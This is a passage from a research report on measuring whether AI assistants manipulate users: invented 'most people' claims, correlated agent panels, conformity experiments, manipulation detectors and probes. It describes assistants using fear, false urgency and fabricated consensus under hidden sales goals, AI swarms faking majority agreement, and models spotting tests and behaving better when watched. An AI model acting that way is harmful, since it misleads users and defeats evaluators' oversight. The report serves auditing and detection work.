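3. Check its truth. The source has to match the claim's number, group and date. A survey showing that 60% of people in their fifties have tried some kind of sleep aid does not support a claim about this tablet.
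4. Check its relevance to the decision. Popularity is a good reason to choose a messaging app, because the app is useless unless the user's friends have it. It is a poor reason to think that a tablet is safe with the user's heart medicine.
5. Compare the response with one that omits the claim. The auditor deletes the line and keeps everything else. If nothing remains to support the recommendation, it rested on the crowd alone. Giving the two versions to different people then tests whether the line changes minds.

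The first three steps produce a simple measure of propensity, the unsupported-consensus rate:

$$U=\frac{\text{consensus claims without adequate support}}{\text{responses examined}}$$

A claim lacks adequate support if the auditor finds no source for it, or finds one that does not match the claim. Suppose an assistant with a product to sell makes 80 consensus claims in 500 responses about sleep, and 60 of them lack support. Its rate of unsupported claims is 60/500, or 0.12 per response. If it makes only 5 unsupported claims in 500 responses when it has nothing to sell, the sales goal probably accounts for most of the difference.

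Two other figures help to interpret the rate. The first is the share of responses with at least one unsupported claim, because a few responses with dozens of these claims can raise the rate. The second is the share of consensus claims that lack support, here 75%, because an assistant that rarely mentions other people will have a low rate even if it invents every majority it mentions.

Unsupported claims are not always false. An assistant without a search engine may correctly recall a survey but fail to cite it, so auditors should separately count the claims they can show to be false. The rate of unsupported claims also misses true but irrelevant claims about what most people think, and agents that agree without pointing it out.

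### Why agreeing copies are not independent witnesses

If five doctors examine a patient separately and reach the same diagnosis, they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake. Copies of one language model often do make the same mistake, because they have the same training.

A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent opinions a group is worth. Suppose $n$ agents each make an estimate, their errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of $r$. The variance of their average is

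$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr].$$

The average of $m$ independent agents would have a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number of agents:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Five agents count as five if they are uncorrelated, but only as 5/4.6, or about 1.1, if their correlation $r$ is 0.9. Adding more agents at that correlation barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$, which is about 1.11.

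The correlation $r$ has to be between the agents' errors, not their answers. Two excellent doctors will agree on most patients because both are right. Researchers therefore estimate $r$ from questions with known answers.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, which would almost never happen with independent models. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent models of the same accuracy.

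Other tasks give similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so better models will not necessarily be more independent. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people would be equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5.

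A user who sees only the verdicts cannot tell which kind of panel they are facing. As Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out, a unanimous panel looks the same whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong. Suppose each of five advisers answers yes-or-no questions with 70% accuracy. If they are independent and all agree, the probability that they are right is

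$$\frac{0.7^5}{0.7^5+0.3^5}\approx 98.6\%.$$

If they are copies that always give the same answer, it is still 70%. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that people often treat correlated signals as independent, so many users would probably assume a figure closer to the first one.

Too little disagreement can be a sign that a panel's agents are not independent. Five independent agents with 70% accuracy would be unanimous on only about 17% of questions. Even with 20 independent agents who are each right 90% of the time, Sasahara and colleagues calculate that at least two would dissent about 61% of the time. An auditor who finds constant unanimity should suspect a lack of independence after ruling out easy questions as the cause.

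The formula overstates the evidence from a rigged panel. If a seller instructs five agents to praise the tablet, they will praise it whatever the facts are, so their agreement is no evidence that it is good. Even an effective number of 1 is too high, because it is only justified if at least one agent honestly tried to get the answer right.

### Popularity labels and early votes

The best evidence that popularity changes behaviour comes from experiments on people that did not involve AI. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people could download songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the songs, while others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each one. The researchers divided the second group into eight populations, each with its own download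 counts, so they could compare how the same songs did in each.

Visible counts made the successful songs more dominant and made it harder to predict which songs would succeed. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any outcome was possible for the rest.

Those download counts were real. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, reversed the popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although the very best songs eventually recovered. A made-up count can create the evidence that later seems to confirm it, so an auditor should check when a claim became true as well as whether it is true now.

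A single false vote can influence later ratings. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly gave some new comments on a news site an artificial first vote. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. An artificial up-vote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised comments' final ratings by 25% on average. An artificial down-vote had no lasting effect because other users corrected it. Auditors who tested only negative signals could therefore wrongly conclude that readers are hard to sway.

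Downloads and votes are weak evidence about beliefs, since people may download a popular song just to find out why it is popular. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) measures more of the steps between seeing a social signal and acting on it. In its survey experiment, participants saw an organisation's posts with supportive comments, opposing comments, both or none. Supportive and opposing comments both increased viewing time, by up to 43%, but opposing comments reduced donations by 7.2%. Measuring only viewing time would have missed this harm to the organisation.

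Comments also contain arguments, so the drop in donations was not necessarily due to social proof. Real Facebook users wrote the comments, so the result applies to AI-written comments or reviews only if readers react to those the same way. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) argues that networks of AI accounts could plant a story in many communities at once and create an illusion of majority agreement. The experiments on false popularity make this plausible, but the paper does not measure how many people such a network would convince.

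### People facing several AI agents

Experiments with groups of AI agents are newer and much smaller. In the best-controlled one, *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), Song, Tan and colleagues had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five chatbots. The arguments were the same in all three conditions. A single chatbot made all the arguments, while groups of chatbots took turns making them. Participants knew they were talking to AI.

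Three chatbots that disagreed with a participant moved the participant's opinion towards theirs by an average of 0.51 points on a 6-point scale. A single disagreeing chatbot moved it 0.16 points in the other direction. Five chatbots had no more effect than three. These averages are imprecise because each condition had only about 30 people, and the number of chatbots made a clear difference on only one of the two topics.

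People may be influenced more by whether advisers all agree than by how many advisers there are. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people to make 50 predictions each, such as whether a person in a 1990s US census earned more than $50,000. Participants answered, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again. The advisers were simple statistical models, each 70% accurate, with explanations written by GPT-4o. The number of advisers had little effect on how much people relied on them.

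Participants were much more likely to adopt the majority's answer when the advisers were unanimous. On the income task with three advisers, participants who disagreed with the majority switched to its answer 84% of the time when all three advisers agreed and 44% of the time when one dissented. Participants who were right when the majority was wrong kept their answer 21% of the time against a unanimous panel and 60% of the time against a divided one.

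In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, however, unanimity arose when the advisers happened to agree and was not randomly assigned, so the unanimous cases may have differed in other ways. Following a unanimous panel was also partly sensible, because imperfect advisers who agree are often right. The harm was in the cases where people gave up a correct answer.

In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) randomly varied how many of three GPT-4o agents opposed each of 127 participants. Either all three opposed the participant throughout, only one did, or the opposition grew from one agent to three. On factual questions, opinions changed fastest and most when all three agents were opposed from the start. The change was 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations larger than when opposition grew gradually, depending on when they measured it. On questions of value,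 the differences were small and inconsistent.

That comparison counts movement in any direction, including away from the agents. Three opponents also probably made more opposing arguments than one, so it is hard to separate the effect of their agreement from the effect of their arguments. An obviously staged consensus can also backfire, as some participants thought the agents sounded scripted, suspected coordination and became more attached to their original view.

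Only one of these experiments, a pilot with 29 participants, tested the "people like you" form of social proof. Feng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change*, had each participant discuss charity with five agents whose age, gender, ethnicity and occupation either matched the participant's or did not. Average donations rose from $0.23 to $1.04 with matched agents, and from $0.16 to $0.38 with unmatched ones. The agents also gave reasons to donate, and there was no control group without agents, so the rise can't be attributed to social proof alone. In groups this small, a few generous people could also shift the average.

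Earlier work with robots was mixed too. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes two robot versions of Asch's line experiment, one that found significant conformity and one that didn't. It also describes a study in which children conformed but adults tended to resist.

Together, the chatbot studies make it likely that several agreeing agents can sway people more than a single agent can, at least on some questions, but they do not reliably estimate how much more. They also tested agents that visibly agreed, so they do not show how people respond when a single assistant merely claims that others agree, as in the tablet example.

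### Language models follow majorities too

Auditors often use language models to score conversations or to play the part of users. This is risky when measuring social proof, because claims that most people agree influence the models too.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four small open models answer questions, see the answers of six invented peers, and answer again. When the peers were divided, the models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9%. Unanimous correct peers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models fixed from 32.7% to 51.5%. The effect may be smaller partly because the questions the models had got wrong were harder. When the peers were unanimously wrong, one model abandoned 95.5% of its correct answers and another abandoned 18.4%.

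Larger models seem to resist better, depending on who the majority is. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four larger models reading questions and told them that nine others had all given the same answer, which was in fact wrong. The models followed the majority 36.5% of the time when it was described as experts and 16.0% of the time when it was described as other LLMs. They got 10% to 12% of these questions wrong without being told what others had answered, so claiming that other LLMs agreed had only a small effect.

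Models can conform even when there is no correct answer to learn. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) gave models a preference, such as displaying apples instead of bananas in a room, told them that others preferred the opposite, and had them vote. Four of six models switched more often when the vote was public than when it was anonymous. Making the vote public barely affected a fifth, GPT-5.1, but it switched much more often when the prompt added that its vote would affect a later evaluation. An auditor who uses these models as simulated users will get this behaviour whether or not the models feel any social pressure.

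A model that judges other models' answers may accept an invented majority as evidence. Qu and colleagues cite research in which majority votes changed such judges' verdicts. An auditor can test for this by giving the judge pairs of answers that are identical except that one cites a made-up majority. If the judge rates that version as more accurate, its scores are unsuitable for measuring claims that other people agree.

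Simulated users have a different problem because their susceptibility depends on how they are set up. In *CoBRA*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2025) found that the same written persona behaved differently on different models. They tested responses to the framing of gains and losses, but their toolkit can also measure and adjust an agent's tendency to follow the crowd. An audit with such agents could find a strong or weak effect of social proof depending on how that tendency is set, so the setting has to come from data on real people.

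### Removing the speaker

Even experiments that find models conform need a better control. A typical experiment shows a model several peers who all give the same wrong answer, so the model sees both a group in agreement and a repeated answer. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, separated the two by repeating the answer without attributing it to anyone. They tested six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

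| What the model saw before answering again | Correct answers it abandoned |
| --- | --- |
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| A wrong answer stated six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same answer from six named peers, in a conversational style | 66.8% |
| The same answer from a panel of six experts | 79.4% |

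Without the third row, a researcher would compare the expert panel with the request to double-check and attribute a 69-point increase to social influence. About 56 of those points remain when the answer has no speaker, and the expert panel adds the other 13. Attributing the answer to numbered people reduced its effect.

A model might read an unattributed statement as coming from the user. Hu and Qu tried to rule this out by putting the wrong answer inside a "corrupted log", and the models still abandoned 67.7% of their correct answers. The rate fell to 15.2% when the repeated answer was an option that did not exist, so the models were not simply changing their answers whenever more text appeared.

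Studies that vary the number of speakers should also compare distinct speakers with repeated statements. In a separate test on two of the models, six copies of one unattributed line overturned 74.7% of correct answers, while six differently named speakers overturned 62.7%. A model that changes its answer after hearing from six speakers may therefore be responding to repetition rather than to the number of speakers. Hu and Qu recommend reporting the rates for a plain second attempt, the answer without a speaker and the answer with one, along with the difference between the last two.

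The percentages come from small models and should not be used to predict human behaviour, but the same design works for people. To test the line about the tablet, researchers could give one group the plain facts, a second group the facts plus "This tablet is a good choice", and a third group the facts plus "Most people your age choose this tablet". Comparing the third group with the second comes much closer to isolating the effect of citing other people's choices, because both groups receive a recommendation. A comparison with the first group would mix that effect with the effect of the recommendation itself.

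## Detecting manipulative tactics with classifiers and language-model judges

An auditor can take several minutes to check a single claim about what most people think or do, and a popular assistant answers millions of questions. Most attempts to measure how often assistants use manipulative tactics therefore use software to label the responses. The software is either a classifier, which is a model trained on examples that people have labelled, or a language-model judge, which is a language model instructed to label or score another model's output.

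### From a list of tactics to a rate

Classifiers and language-model judges both require a list of tactics and a definition of each. People use the definitions to label a few hundred or a few thousand examples. Developers train a classifier on most of those examples and test it on the rest. A judge needs only a prompt containing the definitions, but its developers still need labelled examples to measure how often it is wrong. Either kind of detector scores each response for each tactic and flags the response if the score passes a cut-off. A system's rate for a tactic is the share of its responses flagged for that tactic.

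Suppose the assistant answers the question about the sleep tablet with "It puts 90% of people to sleep within 20 minutes. Every bad night does damage you may never undo. Most people your age already take it." In *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025), people labeled simulated chatbot conversations for seven tactics, and two of the paper's definitions might apply to this answer.

They define fear enhancement as drawing someone's attention to a feared result of refusing a request and intensifying that fear to make them comply. The sentence about damage fits this definition whether or not it exaggerates, but an annotator who believes the damage is real may still hesitate to label it as fear enhancement.

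Their definition of peer pressure is narrower, requiring the speaker to suggest that refusing will make the person seem less worthy or appealing to their peers. The line about people of the user's age doesn't suggest that, so a strict annotator would not apply the label, though a lenient one would. Akbulut and colleagues' label, "social conformity pressure", comes closer because it covers pressure to follow a group's norms. It still requires pressure, so a calm claim about an invented majority could fit neither label.

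Annotators might also disagree about whether "every bad night" creates false urgency, since it hints that the user should act soon without setting a deadline. Such disagreements are lost in the final label. Contro and colleagues used a seven-point scale and counted a tactic as present if the average rating reached 4, so ratings of 2, 4 and 6 would produce the same label as three ratings of 4.

### What the datasets label

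The best-known older dataset, *MentalManip*, covers manipulation by people rather than chatbots. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) built it by labelling 4,000 dialogues from film scripts. They found candidates by training a filter and searching for 175 phrases that manipulators often use, such as "You are too sensitive" (an example from Dartmouth's account of the work). Film characters manipulate more theatrically than chatbots do. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection via Data Augmentation* (2025) instead takes 5,000 dialogues from web videos, which include the hesitations and interruptions that scripts leave out.

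Later projects test chatbots directly. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 660 prompts designed to provoke undesirable behaviour, such as favouring the developer's own products. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces PersuSafety, in which one language model tries to persuade another over up to 15 turns. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2025) pairs harmful answers with safe ones. The most recent benchmark, *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), gives models a hidden goal and has them talk to a simulated user for four turns.

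| Dataset | Material | Labels | Fear, urgency or social proof | Check on the labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MentalManip, Wang and colleagues | 4,000 film dialogues | 11 techniques, 5 vulnerabilities | Intimidation is the nearest to fear; no label for the others | Fleiss' kappa 0.596 |
| ChatbotManip, Contro and colleagues | 553 simulated conversations | 7 tactics | Fear and peer pressure, but not urgency | Krippendorff's alpha 0.61 for manipulation in general |
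| DarkBench, Kran and colleagues | 660 prompts, one response each | 6 behaviours | None | Three judge models; experts reviewed samples |
| PersuSafety, Liu and colleagues | 572 persuasion tasks | 15 tactics | Fear, and one label for false scarcity and urgency | Reviewers accepted 92.6% of the judge's scores |
| DarkPatterns-LLM, Asif and colleagues | 401 prompts with paired answers | 7 types of harm | None | Fleiss' kappa 0.68 |
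| CogManip, Yue and colleagues | 1,000 scenarios | 15 strategies | Urgency; fear falls under "emotional blackmail" | Correlation of 0.459 between judge and people |

None of the six benchmarks labels all three cues separately. Akbulut and colleagues do, using a judge with separate definitions of fear, false urgency or scarcity, and conformity pressure. Asif and colleagues built a detector with dimensions for social proof and scarcity, but their dataset labels only the type of harm, such as "emotional" or "economic". Those labels cannot show whether the detector recognises either cue. Most of the benchmarks give almost no information about how often a system falsely claims that most people hold a view or do something.

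### How far people agree

Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha measure how much annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. Both have the form

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators each call 90% of conversations manipulative, they will agree on 82% of them by luck alone ($0.9^2+0.1^2$). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44.

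People agree moderately about whether a conversation is manipulative and less about which tactic it contains. Three annotators read each of the 4,000 film dialogues in MentalManip, and all three agreed on whether manipulation was present for 2,915 of them. In ChatbotManip, agreement between annotators (alpha) was 0.59 for peer pressure, 0.40 for fear enhancement and 0.24 for emotional blackmail. Peer pressure therefore seems easier to recognise than fear enhancement, which requires annotators to judge whether an appeal to fear is excessive.

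Contro and colleagues prefer another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which works better when one answer is much more common than the other. Measured this way, agreement about emotional blackmail is 0.76 instead of 0.24. The annotators mostly agreed that the tactic was absent, which is easy when a tactic is rare, and AC1 gives that agreement more weight. The lower figure is a more useful warning for an auditor trying to find emotional blackmail.

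### How well detectors match people

A detector's precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Its recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of manipulative texts it flags. Contro and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, with a much smaller classifier they trained on their own dataset.

| Label | Gemini precision | Gemini recall | Small classifier precision | Small classifier recall |
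| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fear enhancement | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Peer pressure | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Manipulation in general | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Gemini found nearly all the fear appeals, but more than half of its flags for fear were counted as wrong. Some of those flags are disputable rather than clearly wrong, because the annotators agreed so little with each other. The precision of 0.87 for manipulation in general is also less impressive than it looks, because Contro and colleagues had told the chatbot to manipulate in most of the conversations. A detector that flagged everything would have been right about two thirds of the time or more.

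Naming the techniques used in film dialogue is harder still. In *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), four ways of prompting a model to find denial, evasion, feigned innocence and rationalisation in MentalManip all scored an F1 of 0.16 or less. According to Dartmouth, the models in the original study, especially the smaller ones, also tended to mistake foul or toxic language for manipulation. Measuring emotion wouldn't have helped, because Wang and colleagues found similar mixtures of emotions in manipulative and innocent dialogues, with joy and anger the most common in both.

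Some tests cannot reveal false alarms. Asif and colleagues report that models detected between 65% and 91% of harmful answers, depending on the model and the type of harm. But they asked the models to classify only the harmful answer from each pair, so a model that labeled every text unsafe would have got the safe-or-unsafe question right every time.

How researchers check a judge matters as much as the score it gets. Liu and colleagues' reviewers confirmed 92.6% of their judge's scores, but they saw its answers before correcting the ones they disagreed with, and people tend to accept a plausible answer that is already in front of them. Yue and colleagues had 14 people score 1,680 dialogues independently. The correlation with their judge was 0.459, so the two sets of scores shared about 21% of their variation. This is strong evidence that the correlation isn't zero. Yue and colleagues also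 call it strong evidence that the judge is reliable, but a judge with this correlation can still misjudge most individual conversations.

To check a judge properly, annotators should label responses without seeing its scores, and the results should list errors for each tactic separately. The sample should include many responses that the judge did not flag, since missed cases can only be found there. It should also include difficult innocent cases, such as an alarming but accurate warning about a drug interaction. Judges may also favour models from their own family. Kran and colleagues found that Gemini rated Gemini models as less biased towards their own brand than the GPT and Claude judges did. Judges can also be swayed by false claims that most people hold a view, so they need a separate test for this before anyone uses them to detect social proof.

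### What the benchmarks report about models

The older results are mainly of historical interest. In DarkBench, 14 models from 2024 or earlier showed the undesirable behaviour in 48% of responses on average, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. In ChatbotManip, annotators found manipulation in 84% of the conversations where the researchers had asked for it, 75% of those where they had asked only for persuasion, and 10% of those where they had asked the chatbot to be helpful. Fear enhancement appeared in 27% of the conversations written to be persuasive. One model wrote both sides of each conversation, so these figures describe how GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 wrote the part of a persuasive chatbot, which may differ from how they would have treated a user.

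In PersuSafety, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the unethical tasks but used more unethical tactics than most other models in the tasks it accepted. Liu and colleagues infer that a model's willingness to refuse is separate from its willingness to persuade fairly. That may be true, but they scored each model only on the tasks it accepted, so a model that refused most tasks was scored on a smaller, different set. The persuaders' instructions also listed the unethical tactics as strategies they could use.

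CogManip covers newer models. Yue and colleagues had a judge score each dialogue from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, for a maximum total of 150. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had average totals above 30, significantly higher than each of the other nine models. All four were among the study's most capable models, but capability can't fully explain their scores, because GPT-5.4 was at least as capable as three of them and scored lower.

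The most common strategies were flattery and excessive empathy, pretending to share the user's goals, and posing as neutral, each averaging above 3 out of 10. False urgency and emotional blackmail both averaged below 1. If the judge's scores are roughly accurate, a detector built only to find alarming language would miss most of these models' manipulation.

These results don't measure how often the models manipulate ordinary users. Each assistant received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, and had to write a private plan for reaching the goal before every reply. The judge read those plans along with the replies. Its instructions said that one extra empathetic sentence could count as manipulation and that it should "not give 0 lightly". Totals such as 30 are therefore useful for ranking models tested under the same conditions, but not as absolute measures of manipulation.

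### Why most flags can be wrong

Detecting manipulation is harder in real use than on a benchmark, because manipulation is probably much rarer in real use. Suppose 1% of 10,000 responses are manipulative, and a detector has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, where specificity is the share of innocent responses that it correctly leaves alone. The detector would catch 85 of the 100 manipulative responses, but it would also wrongly flag 495 innocent ones.

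| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulative | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Innocent | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 580 | 9,420 | 10,000 |

Only 85 of the 580 flags, or about 15%, are right. On a benchmark where 70% of the responses are manipulative, about 98% of the same detector's flags would be right, so its precision on the benchmark is a poor guide to its precision in use.

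Wang and colleagues encountered this problem while building MentalManip. They used GPT-4 to search a large collection of film dialogues for manipulation, then checked 1,378 of the dialogues it flagged. Only about a third (464) were manipulative.

Improving specificity helps more than improving sensitivity. Catching all 100 manipulative responses would raise the share of correct flags only from 15% to 17%, but a specificity of 99.5% would raise it to about 63%. A second check on the flagged responses also helps. If the second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 74% of the responses flagged twice would be manipulative. But two language models are unlikely to make independent mistakes, so a person should do the second check if the consequences are serious.

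The error rate matters even more when users see the flags. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an interface that shows a notice when it detects manipulative pressure, highlights the suspect words and names a possible hidden incentive behind them. If most notices were false, users would probably learn to dismiss them or come to distrust an honest assistant.

### Correcting the rate

An auditor who wants only the overall rate doesn't need every flag to be right. If $p$ is the true share of manipulative responses, the detector will flag

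$$\text{observed rate}=p\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-p)\times(1-\text{specificity}).$$

Solving for $p$ gives the correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

$$p=\frac{\text{observed rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

With the same detector, an observed rate of 9% becomes

$$\frac{0.09+0.95-1}{0.85+0.95-1}=\frac{0.04}{0.80}=5\%.$$

The correction can also change comparisons between assistants. A second assistant with an observed rate of 7% would seem close to the first, but its corrected rate would be 2.5%, half that of the first.

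The result depends heavily on the specificity, which auditors have to estimate. Suppose they tested the detector on 200 non-manipulative responses and it wrongly flagged 10. The 95% confidence interval for the specificity then runs from about 91% to 97%, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 0% to 8%. Testing on several thousand non-manipulative responses would narrow the range considerably. The test responses also have to resemble the ones under audit. A detector tested on cooking questions will probably raise more false alarms on medical ones, where frightening words are often appropriate.

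The formula can give a negative number. For example, an observed rate of 3% would produce −2.5%, which means the detector raised fewer false alarms in use than its test predicted. The auditor should then measure the detector's specificity again instead of reporting zero. The correction also assumes the detector makes the same errors on every system, so a judge that is lenient towards its own model family will distort even the corrected comparison.

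### Single responses and whole conversations

DarkBench examines one response at a time, which takes little compute but misses tactics that take several turns. In CogManip's four-turn dialogues, the judge mostly flagged vague or evasive answers early, made-up facts and false authority in the middle, and emotional blackmail and attempts to create dependence towards the end. This order may partly reflect the judge's instructions to look for strategies planted in one turn and completed in a later one. Still, a test that stopped after the first reply would very likely have missed the emotional pressure.

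Whether a sentence is manipulative can also depend on context. "Most people your age already take it" is fairly harmless if the user asked how common a pill is. It is more troubling if the user said three messages earlier that they hate being the odd one out. A detector needs the whole conversation to distinguish these cases.

A detector that examines replies separately is more likely to wrongly flag something in a longer conversation. If it wrongly flags 5% of non-manipulative replies, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one reply in about 40% of non-manipulative ten-reply conversations ($1-0.95^{10}$). An auditor who counts conversations with any flag will find that long conversations look more manipulative even when they aren't. Auditors can avoid this by measuring sensitivity and specificity for whole conversations, or by reporting flags per reply.

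### Wording, language and the suspicion of a test

Two judges with the same list of tactics can produce very different detection rates if their instructions differ. Liu and colleagues told their judge to be strict and avoid missing any unethical tactic, accepting more false alarms to reduce misses. Auditors should run the judge with several paraphrases of its instructions and report the spread, because small changes in wording can shift a model's scores, as they do when models rate arousal.

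The instructions given to the system under test also affect the results. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to put objectivity and the user's autonomy first, its score for creating dependence fell by 1.41 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 1.03. Telling it to prioritise an outcome, such as keeping the user talking, raised those scores by 0.70 and 0.36. Neither instruction made much difference to how well the simulated user resisted GPT-5.4. A measured rate therefore applies to a model with a particular set of instructions, and companies often keep theirs secret.

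Most of this evidence is in English. CogManip also has Chinese scenarios, but its English versions are machine-translated, and experts checked only a 10% sample. A phrase that sounds like pressure in one language may be ordinary politeness in another, so a detector needs a separate test in each language.

A model may also behave better when a conversation looks like a test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish test conversations from real ones much better than chance. CogManip's tests would be easy to recognise, because the instructions to the assistant contain the headings "Your Hidden KPI" and "User Vulnerabilities". GPT-5.4 may have scored low because it manipulates less or because it recognised the test. Auditors can reduce the problem by reusing real users' questions with ordinary instructions, or by sampling conversations from a deployed system.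 They can also search a model's written reasoning for mentions of a test, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Reading a model's internal activations

A different kind of detector looks at a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The simplest version is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. For a yes-or-no question,

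$$P(\text{yes})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the weights and $b$ a constant. Training changes only $w$ and $b$ and leaves the model itself alone.

In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes to identify whether a person was persuaded, what personality they had, and whether the persuader appealed to logic, emotion or credibility. They trained the probes on the activations of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, as it processed conversations generated by GPT-4o, with only about 100 examples of each kind.

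They then tried the probes on conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity. The probes predicted donations best around the middle of the conversation, when people usually said whether they would give. In conversations written by language models, the best predictions came in the last turn or two, because the simulated person typically didn't agree until then. In one failed appeal, the estimated probability of persuasion dropped sharply just as the person refused.

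The probe's persuasion score rose again when the two speakers said goodbye, because the probe misclassified "Have a nice day!" as a sign of persuasion. Most of the original conversations in the test data ended in success, so the researchers used GPT-4.1 to create more failures. This is another weakness, because a probe might separate successes from failures partly by detecting which texts a machine had written.

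The evidence on tactics is weaker. The probe's estimates of the mix of logical, emotional and credibility appeals were closer to GPT-4.1 nano's than Llama's were when it was prompted directly. But GPT-4.1 nano is only another model, and GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed poorly about these appeals (kappa 0.33). None of the probes had a label for manipulation, and an "emotional appeal" could be an honest description of a child in need.

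The clearest benefit of probes so far is speed. If a system has computed its activations, a probe can score every word with almost no extra computation, whereas a language-model judge has to process the conversation again for each question. This speed would make it practical to screen every conversation and send the suspicious ones to a slower judge or a person.

Probes could in principle also detect what the text doesn't reveal, such as a hidden commission behind an honest but selective answer. Jaipersaud and colleagues did not test this, because their probes used activations from a model processing someone else's conversation, not from the persuader. A test would have to probe the assistant itself and compare cases where it gives the same answer with and without the hidden goal. If the goal is written in the assistant's instructions, the probe may only detect those instructions, which an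 auditor with access to the activations could read anyway. Probes would be more useful for detecting a goal that the model acquired in training, but companies seldom give outside auditors the necessary access to their leading models' activations.

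## Testing whether manipulative language changes beliefs and behaviour

Detectors measure only what a system writes, so researchers have to run experiments on people to find out whether the writing changes anyone's mind. Two studies from March 2026 counted manipulative language and measured belief change in the same conversations. Google DeepMind ran the larger one on its model Gemini 3 Pro. Researchers at MIT and Carnegie Mellon University ran the other, called PUPPET, on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

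Both teams concluded that manipulative language is a poor predictor of how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. That is probably true of simple counts of manipulative cues, but neither study shows that the cues are harmless.

### Three groups and three kinds of decision

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, investing and health in the UK, the US and India. They randomly assigned participants to three groups of about equal size.

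- The cue group talked to Gemini, which had a covert goal and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative cues.
- The goal group talked to Gemini with a covert goal but no instruction to use the cues. The researchers also told the model not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- The card group talked to nobody. They turned over cards that favoured one side.

All participants gave a rating from 0 to 100 before and after conversations of at least five exchanges. They then had two chances to act on their final view, one of which cost them money.

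In the policy experiments, each person discussed one proposal, such as letting American police use live facial recognition in public. They could then sign a petition and give a non-profit some of their bonus, which was $3 in the US. The researchers had invented the non-profits and barred people from leaving the browser window to look them up.

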